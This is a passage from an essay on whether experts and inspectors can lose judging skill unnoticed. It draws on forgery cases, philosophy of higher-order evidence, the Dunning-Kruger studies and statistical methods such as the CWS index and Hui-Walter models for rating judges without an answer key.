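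Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had rejected the Donation about seven years earlier after finding no mention of it in the old histories. Coleman thinks he handled some points better than Valla did. Valla's essay was more thorough, and it eventually convinced most of Europe, especially after Ulrich von Hutten printed it in 1517 and Protestants took it up. But *Valla Grammaticus, Agostino Steuco, and the Donation of Constantine* (Delph, 1996) describes a sixteenth-century Catholic scholar who attacked Valla's methods. Soon after 1600, according to Fried, the church historian Cesare Baronius accepted that the document was false but still insisted that Constantine had made the gift.

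### Whether the skill had been lost

A clerk of Constantine's time would have seen through the decree immediately, if only because he knew which cities existed. This took no special skill, and that knowledge was bound to disappear with his generation. It is harder to say whether the ancient world had scholars who could do what Valla did.

The ancient world had some of the critical skills that Valla used. In about 240, Julius Africanus argued that the biblical story of Susanna couldn't be a translation from Hebrew, because it depends on two puns that work only in Greek. Delph traces Valla's critical tools to Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric in the first century. For much of the Middle Ages, most readers had only incomplete copies of Quintilian, until a complete one turned up in a Swiss monastery in 1416. To this extent, Valla was restoring an old skill that he had learned from a book.

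But part of what Valla did seems to have been new. Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, in *History of Classical Scholarship*, credits him with showing how to tell the periods and styles of Latin apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lorenzo Valla* says that he took the study of the language to an unprecedented level. Quintilian could recognise an old-fashioned word, but he never had to date a text by comparing it with a thousand years of later Latin. The skill kept growing after Valla. He could tell that *banna* did not belong in a fourth-century text, but he could not tell which period it came from. Coleman lists a form of the same word, *banda*, among the clues that point to papal documents of the eighth century.

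Otto of Freising could see the contradictions in the Donation three centuries before Valla, so it isn't a clean case of a society that lost a skill and couldn't tell. Other people had no copy to examine, or trusted the pope more than their own reading. The case does support one of Burja's points, that a wrong verdict can last a very long time. This one took almost seven centuries to overturn. The people who overturned it had no living teacher from Constantine's time, but they had old books that the forger hadn't written.

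### The Vermeers of Han van Meegeren

In 1937, the art historian Abraham Bredius announced in the *Burlington Magazine* that he had seen an unknown painting by Johannes Vermeer, the seventeenth-century Dutch artist. The painting, *The Supper at Emmaus*, was a recent forgery by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. Bredius, who was 82 and one of the most respected authorities on Dutch painting, was inclined to call it Vermeer's masterpiece. The Boymans Museum in Rotterdam acquired it for more than half a million guilders.

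Bredius had reasons to believe the painting was a Vermeer. The signature, the blues and yellows, and the little dots of light on the bread all looked right. The canvas was from the seventeenth century, and the paint was cracked and hard because van Meegeren had mixed it with a synthetic resin and baked it. He had also made the picture fit a theory that some historians hoped to confirm. Vermeer had painted a large biblical scene early in his career, and they suspected that there had been others, influenced by Caravaggio.

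An agent of the dealer Joseph Duveen saw the painting in Paris that autumn and cabled New York that it was "a rotten fake", but the warning made no difference. Over the next six years, van Meegeren sold five more fake Vermeers, most of them cruder than the first.

The later fakes may have been easier to sell because, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman explained in *Languages of Art* (1968), experts judge a possible Vermeer by comparing it with the Vermeers they already accept. Once they had accepted *Emmaus*, they were partly comparing van Meegeren's new fakes with his earlier ones, and each fake they accepted made their idea of a Vermeer more like van Meegeren's work. A false entry in an answer key likewise makes similar mistakes look correct.

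No expert or museum exposed van Meegeren. After the war, the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and he confessed that he had painted it. He then painted another fake Vermeer under guard to prove he could. Chemists found the modern resin in the paint, and a court convicted him in 1947. Even so, the Belgian expert Jean Decoen published a book in 1951 arguing that *Emmaus* was a real Vermeer.

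Many people now find it hard to believe that van Meegeren's forgeries fooled anyone. The faces have heavy eyelids and hollow cheeks, and critics often compare them to 1930s film stars such as Greta Garbo. Someone who saw faces like that in every magazine in 1937 might not have noticed the style. That is probably part of the reason the forgeries look obvious now, but a fake is also much easier to spot when you already know it is one. A fairer test would mix van Meegeren's pictures with little-known Dutch paintings and show them, without labels, to people who had never heard of him.

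There is little sign that Bredius's generation had lost a skill earlier experts had. Most of them missed the same fault because they shared the forger's taste, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The fault became easier to see as fashions changed, which suggests that a later generation can sometimes be the outside judge that Burja's argument rules out.

### The Arch of Constantine

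Changed taste is even harder to separate from lost skill when there is no forger to confess. The standard example is the Arch of Constantine in Rome, which the Senate dedicated to the emperor in 315. Its builders took many of the sculptures from second-century monuments. These older sculptures show lifelike figures who turn, overlap and seem to stand in real space. Sculptors carved the narrow frieze around them for the arch itself. Its figures have large heads and short bodies, and they stand in rows facing the viewer, in clothes marked by simple grooves.

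In a report on Rome's ruins from about 1519, Raphael and his friends praised the older sculptures and called the newer ones crude. Bernard Berenson, who had made his name identifying Renaissance paintings, agreed in *The Arch of Constantine, or The Decline of Form* (1954). He thought the sculptors of 315 carved this way because they had become incompetent, not by choice.

The Viennese art historian Alois Riegl had argued the opposite in *Late Roman Art Industry* (1901). He held that every period has its own artistic aims, and that it is a mistake to fault late Roman sculptors for not achieving something they weren't attempting. On his reading, they wanted symmetry, clear outlines and a strong contrast of light and shadow. A row of people facing forwards, with the emperor in the middle, achieves these aims quite well.

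The best evidence for Riegl is a column base that predates the arch, carved in 161 in honour of the emperor Antoninus Pius. One side shows him and his wife rising to heaven in the graceful classical manner. Two others show squat horsemen riding round squat soldiers, with no attempt at perspective. Rome had plenty of skilled sculptors at the time, so squat figures alone aren't a sign that skill has gone. On the arch itself, somebody also delicately recut the emperors' heads in the older reliefs into new portraits.

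In Berenson's favour, emperors had commissioned few large reliefs in the city during the previous century, so sculptors had little chance to practise. Parts of the frieze look clumsy even if symmetry was the aim. But the builders had less than three years, and haste could explain the second-hand sculptures and some of the clumsiness.

The most useful evidence would be work in which the sculptors of 315 were clearly trying to carve in the classical style. If they did it well when a client asked for it, they had chosen the style of the frieze, but if their attempts got steadily worse over the decades, they were losing the skill. The recut heads come closest to such a test. They suggest that at least some sculptors still had the skill, though carving a face is easier than composing a crowd. Instructions from the people who paid for the frieze would also help, but none survive.

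Both men could be partly right, because a loss of skill can change what people want. Burja suggests in Palladium that Europe may have adopted pacifism partly because it could no longer fight wars. Similarly, Romans who rarely saw a new classical relief may have come to prefer the plainer kind. If so, evidence that taste had changed would not show whether lost skill had caused the change.

### What each kind of change would look like

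We can test living judges, unlike the sculptors of 315. The table below sets out what should happen if members of a profession judge work differently from their predecessors, or seem to. Its entries are inferences from what "skill", "threshold" and "standard" mean, not findings from a study, and nobody has tested them as a set. The second row assumes that judges have become more lenient.

| | Same item judged twice | Agreement among judges | Planted errors caught | Verdicts on old work | Practical outcomes |
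|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost skill** | Less consistent, unless judges rely on a proxy | Lower, or high if they share a proxy | Fewer, with no matching drop in good work rejected | Differ in both directions | More bad work passes, or more good work fails, or both |
| **Moved threshold** | About the same | About the same | Fewer, but less good work rejected too | Differ in one direction, mostly on borderline work | More bad work passes and less good work fails |
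| **Changed standard** | About the same once judges are used to it | May dip, then recovers | Depends on whether the new standard counts them as errors | Differ on particular features | Better, worse or the same |
| **No change** | The same | The same | The same | Match, apart from ordinary slips | The same, unless the work has changed |

Judges who have lost the skill and are guessing will often contradict themselves when they judge the same item twice. But judges who rely on a proxy, like the inspector who went by rust, can be perfectly consistent, and lenient judges are as consistent as strict ones.

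A test with planted errors can't distinguish lost skill from leniency unless someone also counts how much good work the judges reject. The result can also mislead when the standard has changed. Editors who have stopped caring about split infinitives will "miss" a planted one without having lost any skill.

Rechecking old work is probably the most informative test, since it shows which way the verdicts have moved. A lenient inspector will pass some buildings that earlier inspectors narrowly failed, but will hardly ever fail one that they passed. An inspector who has lost the skill will do both. If the code has changed, the disagreements will mostly involve things it now treats differently, such as wooden stairs, and the inspector can usually name the rule. The earlier inspectors may also have been wrong, in which case some of the disagreement is an improvement.

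People care most about results in the world, but those results depend on more than the judges. Suppose inspectors pass 20% of unsafe designs and 80% of safe ones. If 5% of the designs they receive are unsafe, about 1.3% of those they approve will be. If builders get worse and 20% of the designs are unsafe, the share of approved designs that are unsafe rises to about 5.9%, although the inspectors are as good and as strict as before.

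Agreement is the easiest of the five signs to measure, but high agreement is compatible with all four rows of the table. Suppose two editors independently judge an equal mix of sound and unsound manuscripts. They would agree on 68% of them if both were like the strict editor from earlier, 70% if both were like the lenient one, and 59% if both were like the one whose skill had declined. A fall in agreement can therefore be a useful warning. But two editors whose skill had declined could agree on every manuscript if both had started rejecting manuscripts for untidy footnotes.

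## Whether a judge can check their own judgement

An editor who has come to reject manuscripts for their untidy footnotes might start to worry that she can no longer tell sound work from unsound. If she rereads some old manuscripts to check, she will be using the same judgement she is worried about. Her verdicts will probably look right to her even if that judgement has gone bad.

### The pilot and the fuel

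Philosophers usually discuss this circle through an example used in Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008). A pilot wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She does some tricky calculations and concludes that she has. Then she notices she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. The condition can set in without the pilot knowing, according to *Hypoxia*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. Elga quotes a flying magazine's warning that a pilot may even feel more confident than usual.

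In the version in *Higher-Order Evidence*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the pilot also knows that people who do such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time. Her calculation is correct, but Elga thinks she would still be unreasonable to stay confident in it. Rechecking the figures won't help much, because hypoxia could cause the same mistake twice. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation would have no such reason for doubt.

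### Setting the doubted reasoning aside

Calibrationism is the view that people's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable independent evidence suggests they are. Suppose a pilot concludes that she has enough fuel, and she knows that pilots at her altitude are right about this 60% of the time. On this view, she should be 60% sure.

The word "independent" matters, as Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, shows with a cocky pilot who argues like this:

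1. My calculations show that I have enough fuel.
2. So I do have enough fuel.
3. That is what I concluded, so I concluded correctly.
4. So this must be one of the times when the altitude did no harm.

The independence principle rules this out. When people estimate how reliable their reasoning is, they can't use that same reasoning as evidence.

The principle is hard to state precisely. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen considers two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If they are usually equally good at this, each should become much less confident in their own answer. Neither can say "my sum is right, so yours is wrong". But they shouldn't always ignore the figures on the bill. If one friend always makes mistakes with sevens and this bill has three of them, the other should take that into account, and can do so only by looking at the bill.

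Christensen also describes a doctor whose blood test rules out two diseases, the first by a simple inference and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that damages only statistical reasoning. She should still trust her conclusion about the first disease but not the second, even though both come from the same test. She therefore has to set aside her statistical reasoning but can keep the test result as evidence.

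He proposes that people treat themselves as measuring devices. The doctor should ask how likely it is that the patient is healthy, given that a doctor in her condition reached that conclusion in that way. In another of his examples, a woman is 99% sure of her answer to a logic puzzle, then learns that she has taken a drug under which her confident answers are wrong 30% of the time. She should now be about 70% sure.

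This works less well when the doubt also applies to people's estimates of their own reliability. Christensen imagines Isaac, who loathes his country's president and believes the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows his loathing may distort this belief. It may also make him overrate his fairness and underrate that of people who disagree. He should probably be less confident than his estimate suggests, but Christensen doesn't know how much less. Building inspectors proud of their profession would have much the same difficulty estimating how often inspectors are wrong.

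### Whether correct reasoning keeps its force

Some philosophers think the pilot should stay confident. Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, explains the puzzle with a detective who has good evidence against a murder suspect, including fingerprints, and then remembers that he hasn't slept for days. His tiredness has nothing to do with who committed the murder, so it is unclear why he should give up a conclusion that the evidence still supports. Yet it also seems incoherent to hold a belief while thinking that it came from an unreliable process.

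Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies have each defended a version of the view that an ideally rational person would simply follow the evidence about the fuel. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended a compromise in which the pilot stays confident about the fuel but doubts that her evidence supports that confidence.

Neither position helps anyone who might be impaired, because pilots who calculated correctly and pilots who didn't will all believe they are following the evidence. If a hundred pilots in this situation fly on to Hawaii, and the altitude has made their conclusions no better than a coin toss, about fifty will run out of fuel.

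The critics are right, though, that calibration isn't the same as competence. Suppose pilots at this altitude are right 60% of the time, and one of them miscalculates and concludes that he has enough fuel when the gauges show that he doesn't. Schoenfield distinguishes two versions of calibrationism that give this pilot opposite advice. On the first, he should be 60% confident in whatever he concluded, so he should be 60% sure that he has enough fuel. Schoenfield thinks this makes it too easy to be rational, since people could reason terribly and still qualify. On the second, he should be 60% confident in what the gauges support, so he should be 60% sure that he doesn't have enough. But he can't follow that advice, because he has miscalculated what the gauges support. Similarly, an inspector who knows he is right about only 60% of cracks has an accurate view of his skill, but he still isn't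 very good at judging cracks.

### Reasoning as an instrument

Ten years later, Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, asked whether people could treat their own reasoning as they would a thermometer. If p is how likely something seemed before the reading, and r is how often the instrument is right, then after a positive reading the probability is:

pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

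With p at 0.5 and r at 0.9, the answer is 0.9. If the instrument is no better than chance, r is 0.5 and the answer is just p. So someone who was 80% sure before looking at a useless instrument should go back to 80%, not to 50%. Likewise, an inspector who learns that his eye is no better than chance should fall back on how common dangerous walls are. If 5% of them are dangerous, he should give any wall a 5% chance of being dangerous, whatever he thought he saw.

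Schoenfield argues that this breaks down if what the pilot doubts is what it is rational to believe:

1. The pilot is supposed to end up 50% sure that the gauge readings support "enough fuel". Learning that an instrument is useless only returns her to her starting point, so she must have started at 50%.
2. If she is that unsure which answer the readings support, then the readings alone should leave her 50% sure that she has enough fuel.
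3. So the readings alone don't support either answer.
4. A pilot who understands this can't also conclude from her calculations that the readings support "enough fuel".

The word "rational" has to describe both what the instrument measures and how to use it, and it can't consistently do both. Schoenfield suggests that the pilot, when she forms her immediate opinion, is really unsure what she would conclude if she thought the matter through in good conditions. What she would conclude is a fact about her, and she can doubt it without paradox. Schoenfield offers this only as a sketch, but it suggests a more practical question for an experienced inspector than what a crack really shows. He can ask whether he would have passed the wall twenty years ago, and his old reports may help him answer.

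### A gauge that checks itself

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, notes that the reading matches the tank, and counts this as a success for the gauge. She does the same every day and eventually concludes that the gauge is extremely reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum explains in *Tell Me You Love Me* that Vogel meant it as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge does work, so reliabilism seems to let her prove this without testing it.

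She can't tell a good gauge from a broken one with her method, because both will pass her check every time. If she used a dipstick instead, and a good gauge matched it 95% of the time but a bad one only 50%, ten matches in a row would be about 600 times as likely with the good gauge.

Stewart Cohen's *Bootstrapping* gives a version with colour vision, in which a man looks at a series of coloured cards, believes each is the colour it appears to be, and concludes that his eyes are reliable. Cohen accepts that this test could reveal some faults, since the man would have reason to worry if the colours seemed to keep changing. But if red things always looked green to him, the test would not show it.

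According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston held that circular reasoning of this kind can justify people in trusting their senses, based on a track record they compiled with those same senses. This may be true of people whose senses work, and it is hard to see how else anyone could start trusting them. But someone with faulty senses could compile an equally good record, so people can't tell from the record whether their own senses work. Barnett draws the stricter conclusion that people shouldn't rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability.

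A whole field can do what Roxanne did. Suppose a city's inspectors wrongly pass 20 out of every 100 unsafe buildings. A review panel of senior inspectors, who learned from the same teachers, wrongly passes 18 of those 20. The panel finds only two errors and reports that inspectors miss 2% of unsafe buildings, when they miss 20%. If the panel gets worse and wrongly passes all 20, the official error rate will fall to zero.

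Examiners can do the same thing when they measure a course by how many of its students pass their exam, and so can journals that judge their referees by how often they agree with the editor.

### People who overrate themselves

Psychologists have tested whether people who are bad at something can tell that they are. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how they compared with other students. Across the four studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 62nd.

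Kruger and Dunning proposed that in some fields the skill needed to do a task is the same one needed to judge it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to notice. To test this, they asked 17 of the weakest students and 19 of the strongest to grade five other students' grammar tests. The correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. Afterwards, the strong students raised their opinion of their own grammar, but the weak ones didn't lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work.

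In the last study, students tried ten logic puzzles. Those in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Some of them then got a short training packet on this kind of puzzle and went back over their answers. Once they had learned how to solve the puzzles, they could see that they hadn't been able to before, and their average estimate fell from 5.3 to 1.0. A similar group without the training slightly raised theirs.

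Critics think much of the famous gap is a statistical effect. People near the bottom have more room to overrate themselves than to underrate themselves. Scores also depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers tend to be somewhat better than their scores suggest, which is another case of regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression alone should make the best students underrate themselves about as much as the worst overrate themselves, but the errors weren't that even. In 2002, however, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller pointed out that most people also think they are better than average, which would make the errors lopsided.

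In the original logic test, the students put their own reasoning ability at the 66th percentile on average. If every one of them had written "66", the bottom quarter would have overrated themselves by 54 points and the top quarter would have underrated themselves by 20. The real figures were 56 and 12. So most of the pattern would have appeared even if nobody had any idea how they ranked.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* goes further and attributes the effect to the chart, which compares people's scores with a gap calculated from those same scores. This is too dismissive. If people's guesses about themselves were random, the weak ones would still be unaware that they were weak, though they would be no less aware of their own ability than everyone else.

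Later research supports a more modest claim. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's intelligence scores with their own estimates, using methods that avoid the problem with the chart, and found little sign that low scorers' estimates were especially inaccurate. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested thousands of people on grammar and logic, and found that a model fitted the results best if it assumed low scorers were also worse at telling whether an answer was right.

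Weak performers may also have some idea that their estimates are poor. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) found that less able people were more overconfident, but suggests this may be because people generally overrate themselves on hard tasks, and the same task is harder for less able people. It also cites Miller and Geraci (2011), who found that weak students overestimated their results more than strong students did but were less sure of their estimates. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) says the interpretation of the effect is still disputed, but argues that confidence can diverge from performance, especially where people get little independent feedback.

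For the verifier problem, the grading experiment matters more than the famous gap between students' self-ratings and their scores, because it didn't depend on how students rated themselves. It was small, but it suggests that people who are bad at grammar are also worse at judging it, though their grades still tended to follow the true scores. Kruger and Dunning also limited their claim to fields where knowing how to do something is nearly the same as being able to do it. Basketball is different, because a coach may judge a shot well without being able to make it.

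None of the students Kruger and Dunning tested had lost a skill they once had. A judge who used to be good may be harder to convince that her judgement has worsened, because she can remember real successes. Kruger and Dunning also needed the correct answers, or professional comedians' ratings for humour, to show that the students overrated themselves.

### What the doubted skill can't spoil

The pilot has some ways to check her judgement without relying on it. The most important is the figure for how often pilots at her altitude are right. Somebody calculated it by comparing those pilots' answers with the correct ones, so she can use it without trusting her own arithmetic. She can also clip an oximeter to her finger, which measures her blood oxygen rather than how well she is reasoning.

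Inspectors could do something similar. If researchers had tested inspectors who had gone five years without hearing what happened to their buildings, an inspector in that position could use those inspectors' error rate as an estimate of her own. She could also count how many cracked walls she had judged in the past year and how many of them anyone had later opened up, which takes no skill at judging walls.

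An inspector could also arrange to see some of her old cases again without knowing which they were. Contradictory verdicts would suggest that her judgement is unreliable, but consistent ones wouldn't show that it is sound, since she could make the same mistake twice. Outcomes are better evidence if she writes down what she expects beforehand, so that she can't reinterpret her verdicts to fit them.

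The pilot can also radio the gauge readings to someone on the ground and ask for a fresh calculation. This works because the person on the ground is breathing normal air, so a second pilot in the same cockpit would be much less help. An inspector can similarly ask for a check from an engineer who learned the job from different teachers, and preferably from different cases.

### When the whole field is at altitude

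If everyone in a field has the same impairment, there may be nobody unimpaired to ask. Christensen imagines a drug that damages people's reasoning and their ability to correct for its effects. He has no clear idea what a perfectly rational person who had taken it would believe, and doesn't think the independence principle has to supply an answer.

A field needn't doubt itself just because it might be in this position. Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish between having no independent reason to trust one's judgement and having a good independent reason to distrust it. If lacking a reason to trust were enough to require doubt, people would have to give up nearly everything they believe. The pilot's reasons for distrust are an altimeter reading and a known error rate. Inspectors would need comparable evidence, such as evidence that they had stopped getting feedback and that others in that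 position had got worse.

Judges checking their own judgement would also need to know whether they had become careless or their standards had changed. Elga compares two ways a scholar's choice of university might have shaped his philosophical views. If the university made him careless by his own standards, he should become less confident. If it gave him different standards, which he applies perfectly, Elga thinks learning this gives him no new reason for doubt beyond the general worry that anyone might be wrong about anything. This seems reasonable for philosophers, who have little else to check their standards against. Inspectors would still have reason to doubt their standards, because a wall that meets them can fall down.

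A field with good reason to doubt its own judgement would still have some evidence. Its members could consult records from before the suspected decline, as long as they didn't reinterpret them to fit current practice. They could measure how much practice and feedback they were getting. They could train a few beginners on old cases with known outcomes, without telling them what current experts would say, and see whether their verdicts differed from the experts'. And they could track how the work they had approved turned out.

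They could also rely less on the judgement they doubted. The pilot doesn't have to settle whether she can reach Hawaii if there is a closer airport she has plenty of fuel to reach either way. Bridge engineers could use more steel than they thought necessary, or park loaded lorries on a new bridge before opening it. Both would cost money, and a load test wouldn't reveal a part that would rust through in thirty years. Pension advisers would have a harder time, since they can't quickly test a forty-year plan, but they could at least avoid plans that would be ruinous if their judgement was wrong.

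## Measuring judges when no answer key exists

Pension advisers who doubt their own judgement may have no old cases with known outcomes to test it on. But psychologists and statisticians have found ways to learn something about judges from their verdicts alone.

### Giving the same answer twice

A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is perfectly consistent and tells you nothing. One that jumps about at random gives plenty of different readings and is no more use. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau thought of judges in a similar way. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), they argued that an expert has to give different answers to different things and similar answers to similar things. They combined the two requirements in the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS:

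CWS = variation across different items ÷ variation across repeats of the same item

Suppose an inspector rates the danger of three walls from 0 to 100, and later rates them again without recognising them. She gives the first wall 15 and 25, the second 55 and 45, and the third 75 and 85, so her averages are 20, 50 and 80.

1. Her averages are 30 below, equal to and 30 above the overall average of 50. The squares of these differences add up to 1,800. She rated each wall twice, so this is multiplied by 2, then divided by 2 (one less than the number of walls), which leaves 1,800.
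2. Each of her six ratings is 5 away from the average for its wall. The squares add up to 150, and dividing by the three pairs gives 50.
3. Her CWS is 1,800 ÷ 50, or 36.

A colleague who rates each of the same three walls twice, giving 30 and 60 to the first, 70 and 40 to the second, and 50 and 80 to the third, has a CWS of about 0.4. Someone who answered at random on a long test would score about 1.

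If the inspector became stricter and added 10 points to every rating, her CWS wouldn't change. A uniform shift in strictness therefore won't look like lost skill, but it won't show up in the index at all.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from three distances. The researchers calculated each golfer's CWS only from how far the ball rolled, but the resulting ranking correlated 0.68 with a ranking by accuracy. That is impressive, though with twelve golfers the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. In another experiment, twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and the correlation was 0.46.

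For the sums, the index agreed much more closely (0.86) with a measure of accuracy that ignores consistent errors. A student whose answers are always 10% too high does well on that measure and can also do well on CWS, as can a golfer who always hits the ball 20 cm too far.

Comparing people with the group's average answer worked better than CWS in both experiments, with correlations of 0.89 for golf and 0.70 for arithmetic. But Weiss and colleagues recommend this method only for tasks that people do reasonably well, and nobody knows whether a profession that may have lost its skill meets that condition.

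CWS may be more useful for following one person over time. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2005 study of simulated air traffic control in which people's CWS scores kept rising during training after their accident counts had stopped improving. Since CWS picked up these small gains, it might also pick up small losses of skill.

### Pilots and geography students

The index did badly in a test on judgments of dangerous weather. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in flying scenarios. The three groups' index scores didn't differ significantly. The qualified pilots distinguished most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

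People can be consistent because they remember their earlier answers. Pauley and colleagues therefore changed the procedure to make remembering harder and ran it again with qualified pilots. This time, the scores were related to flight experience. But the second study included no geography students, so it doesn't show whether the new procedure would have distinguished them from pilots.

A more serious problem is that the inspector who goes by rust can score very well. Suppose the rustiest of the three walls is the safest, and his pairs of ratings for the walls are 78 and 82, 48 and 52, and 18 and 22. His CWS is 225, about six times that of the first inspector, even though he ranked the walls in reverse order.

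Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who consistently responds to something irrelevant can score well on the index, and that choosing what to measure requires knowledge of the field. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) applied CWS to a study of personnel selection and found that irrelevant attributes were more informative than relevant ones. The researchers could notice this only because someone had already decided which attributes were relevant.

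### Two judges and two piles

Medical researchers often have to compare two tests for a disease when neither is reliable enough to serve as an answer key. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) discusses 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who were tested for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. These results would fit perfectly if the stool examination was always right and the blood test gave many false positives, but also if the blood test was always right and the stool examination missed most of the infections.

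*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that the error rates of two tests can be estimated without knowing who has the disease, if both tests are given to two groups of people and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. The same method works for two judges who both assess two piles of work, if one pile has a larger share of good work.

Each item has one of four outcomes: both judges reject it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 1, so one pile gives three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of the pile that is bad, the share of bad work each judge catches, and the share of good work each wrongly rejects. A second pile gives three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own share of bad work, so two piles give six numbers for six unknowns.

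Suppose judge A catches 90% of bad work and passes 80% of good work, while judge B catches 70% and passes 90%. Half of the first pile is bad, and a tenth of the second. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the share of the first pile that both reject is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.325

The other shares follow in the same way:

| | First pile | Second pile |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 0.325 | 0.081 |
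| Only A rejects | 0.225 | 0.189 |
| Only B rejects | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Neither rejects | 0.375 | 0.651 |

A researcher would see only this table and have to infer the rest. Let p and q be the unknown shares of bad work in the two piles. A judge's gap is the share of bad work the judge catches minus the share of good work the judge rejects.

1. A rejects 55% of the first pile and 27% of the second, a difference of 0.28. B rejects 40% and 16%, a difference of 0.24. Each difference is the judge's gap times (p − q). Multiplying the two differences gives 0.0672, which is A's gap × B's gap × (p − q)².
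2. If the verdicts were unrelated, both judges would reject 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 of the first pile. They actually reject 0.325, which is 0.105 more. In the second pile, the excess is 0.0378. These excesses are A's gap × B's gap × p(1 − p) for the first pile, and the same with q for the second.
3. Dividing each excess by 0.0672 removes the gaps. It leaves p(1 − p) = 1.5625(p − q)² and q(1 − q) = 0.5625(p − q)².
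4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p = 0.5. It then follows that (p − q)² = 0.16, so q is either 0.1 or 0.9.

If q is 0.1, the piles differ by 0.4, so A's gap is 0.28 ÷ 0.4 = 0.7 and B's is 0.6. From these the researcher can recover all four original rates. With real samples the shares are noisy, so Hui and Walter look for the values that make the observed results most likely.

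The rates also give each judge's d′, about 2.12 for A and 1.81 for B. The method can therefore separate a judge's skill from their threshold without an answer key, which neither CWS nor a count of rejected work can do.

### The mirror solution

The other answer, q = 0.9, fits the table just as well:

| | First solution | Mirror solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work in the first pile | 50% | 50% |
| Bad work in the second pile | 10% | 90% |
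| Bad work that A catches | 90% | 20% |
| Good work that A wrongly rejects | 20% | 90% |
| Bad work that B catches | 70% | 10% |
| Good work that B wrongly rejects | 10% | 70% |

In the mirror solution, the good and bad items are swapped. Both judges can still tell them apart, but they reject the good work and pass the bad, so their d′ values keep the same size but change sign. Judging more items wouldn't show which solution is correct, because every possible set of results has a mirror solution.

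Researchers have to choose between the two on other grounds. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* says this is usually easy, since a laboratory is much more likely to detect 90% of what it looks for than to have a false-positive rate of 90%. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, calls the choice a purely subjective matter of prior belief.

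The researcher has to assume that human judges do better than chance. This is usually reasonable, because judges who have lost their skill will tend to guess rather than consistently choose the wrong answer. But judges who rely on a proxy for quality can do worse than chance if the proxy becomes more common in bad work than in good. An editor who trusts polished papers will do worse than a coin toss if fraudulent authors start to polish their papers more carefully than honest ones do.

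### When judges make the same mistakes

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions behind the Hui–Walter method. The piles must contain different shares of bad work, each judge must perform equally well on both piles, and the judges must make their mistakes independently of one another.

The second assumption may be harder to meet with people than with blood tests. In the luggage experiments, people missed far more targets when targets were rare, so inspectors might judge differently in a pile with few bad items. Shuffling the piles together before anyone judges them should prevent this, as long as the researcher records which pile each item came from.

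The independence condition is harder to meet. It requires that once you know whether an item is bad, knowing A's verdict doesn't help you predict B's. Judges with the same teachers or habits probably won't meet this condition, and AI models often make the same errors as one another.

Suppose B misses everything that A misses, but the judges are otherwise as before. They now agree more often, and the same arithmetic gives a result of A catching 102% of the bad work. An impossible number like this is a sign that the judges' mistakes aren't independent. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes a method for three judges that can similarly detect when its own assumption is false.

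But correlated errors can also produce plausible numbers. Suppose builders start to use a new material, and neither judge recognises the faults it can have, so both treat a wall with those faults exactly as they would treat a good one. In the first pile, 50% of the walls have old kinds of fault and 20% have the new kind. In the second pile, the figures are 10% and 20%. The judges' verdicts will then produce the same table as in the first example. A researcher will conclude that half of the first pile is bad, and that A catches 90% of the bad walls and B catches 70%. In fact 70% of the pile is bad, and A catches only 70% of the bad walls and B only 53%. The calculation counts walls with the new faults as good, so missing them doesn't lower either judge's score.

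The size of the problem depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Kadane cites earlier work on two tests which found little effect when the correlation was below 0.2 and a substantial one when it was above 0.4.

### Adding more judges

More judges provide more information. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, Hui and Walter showed that with R judges, the number of piles has to be at least:

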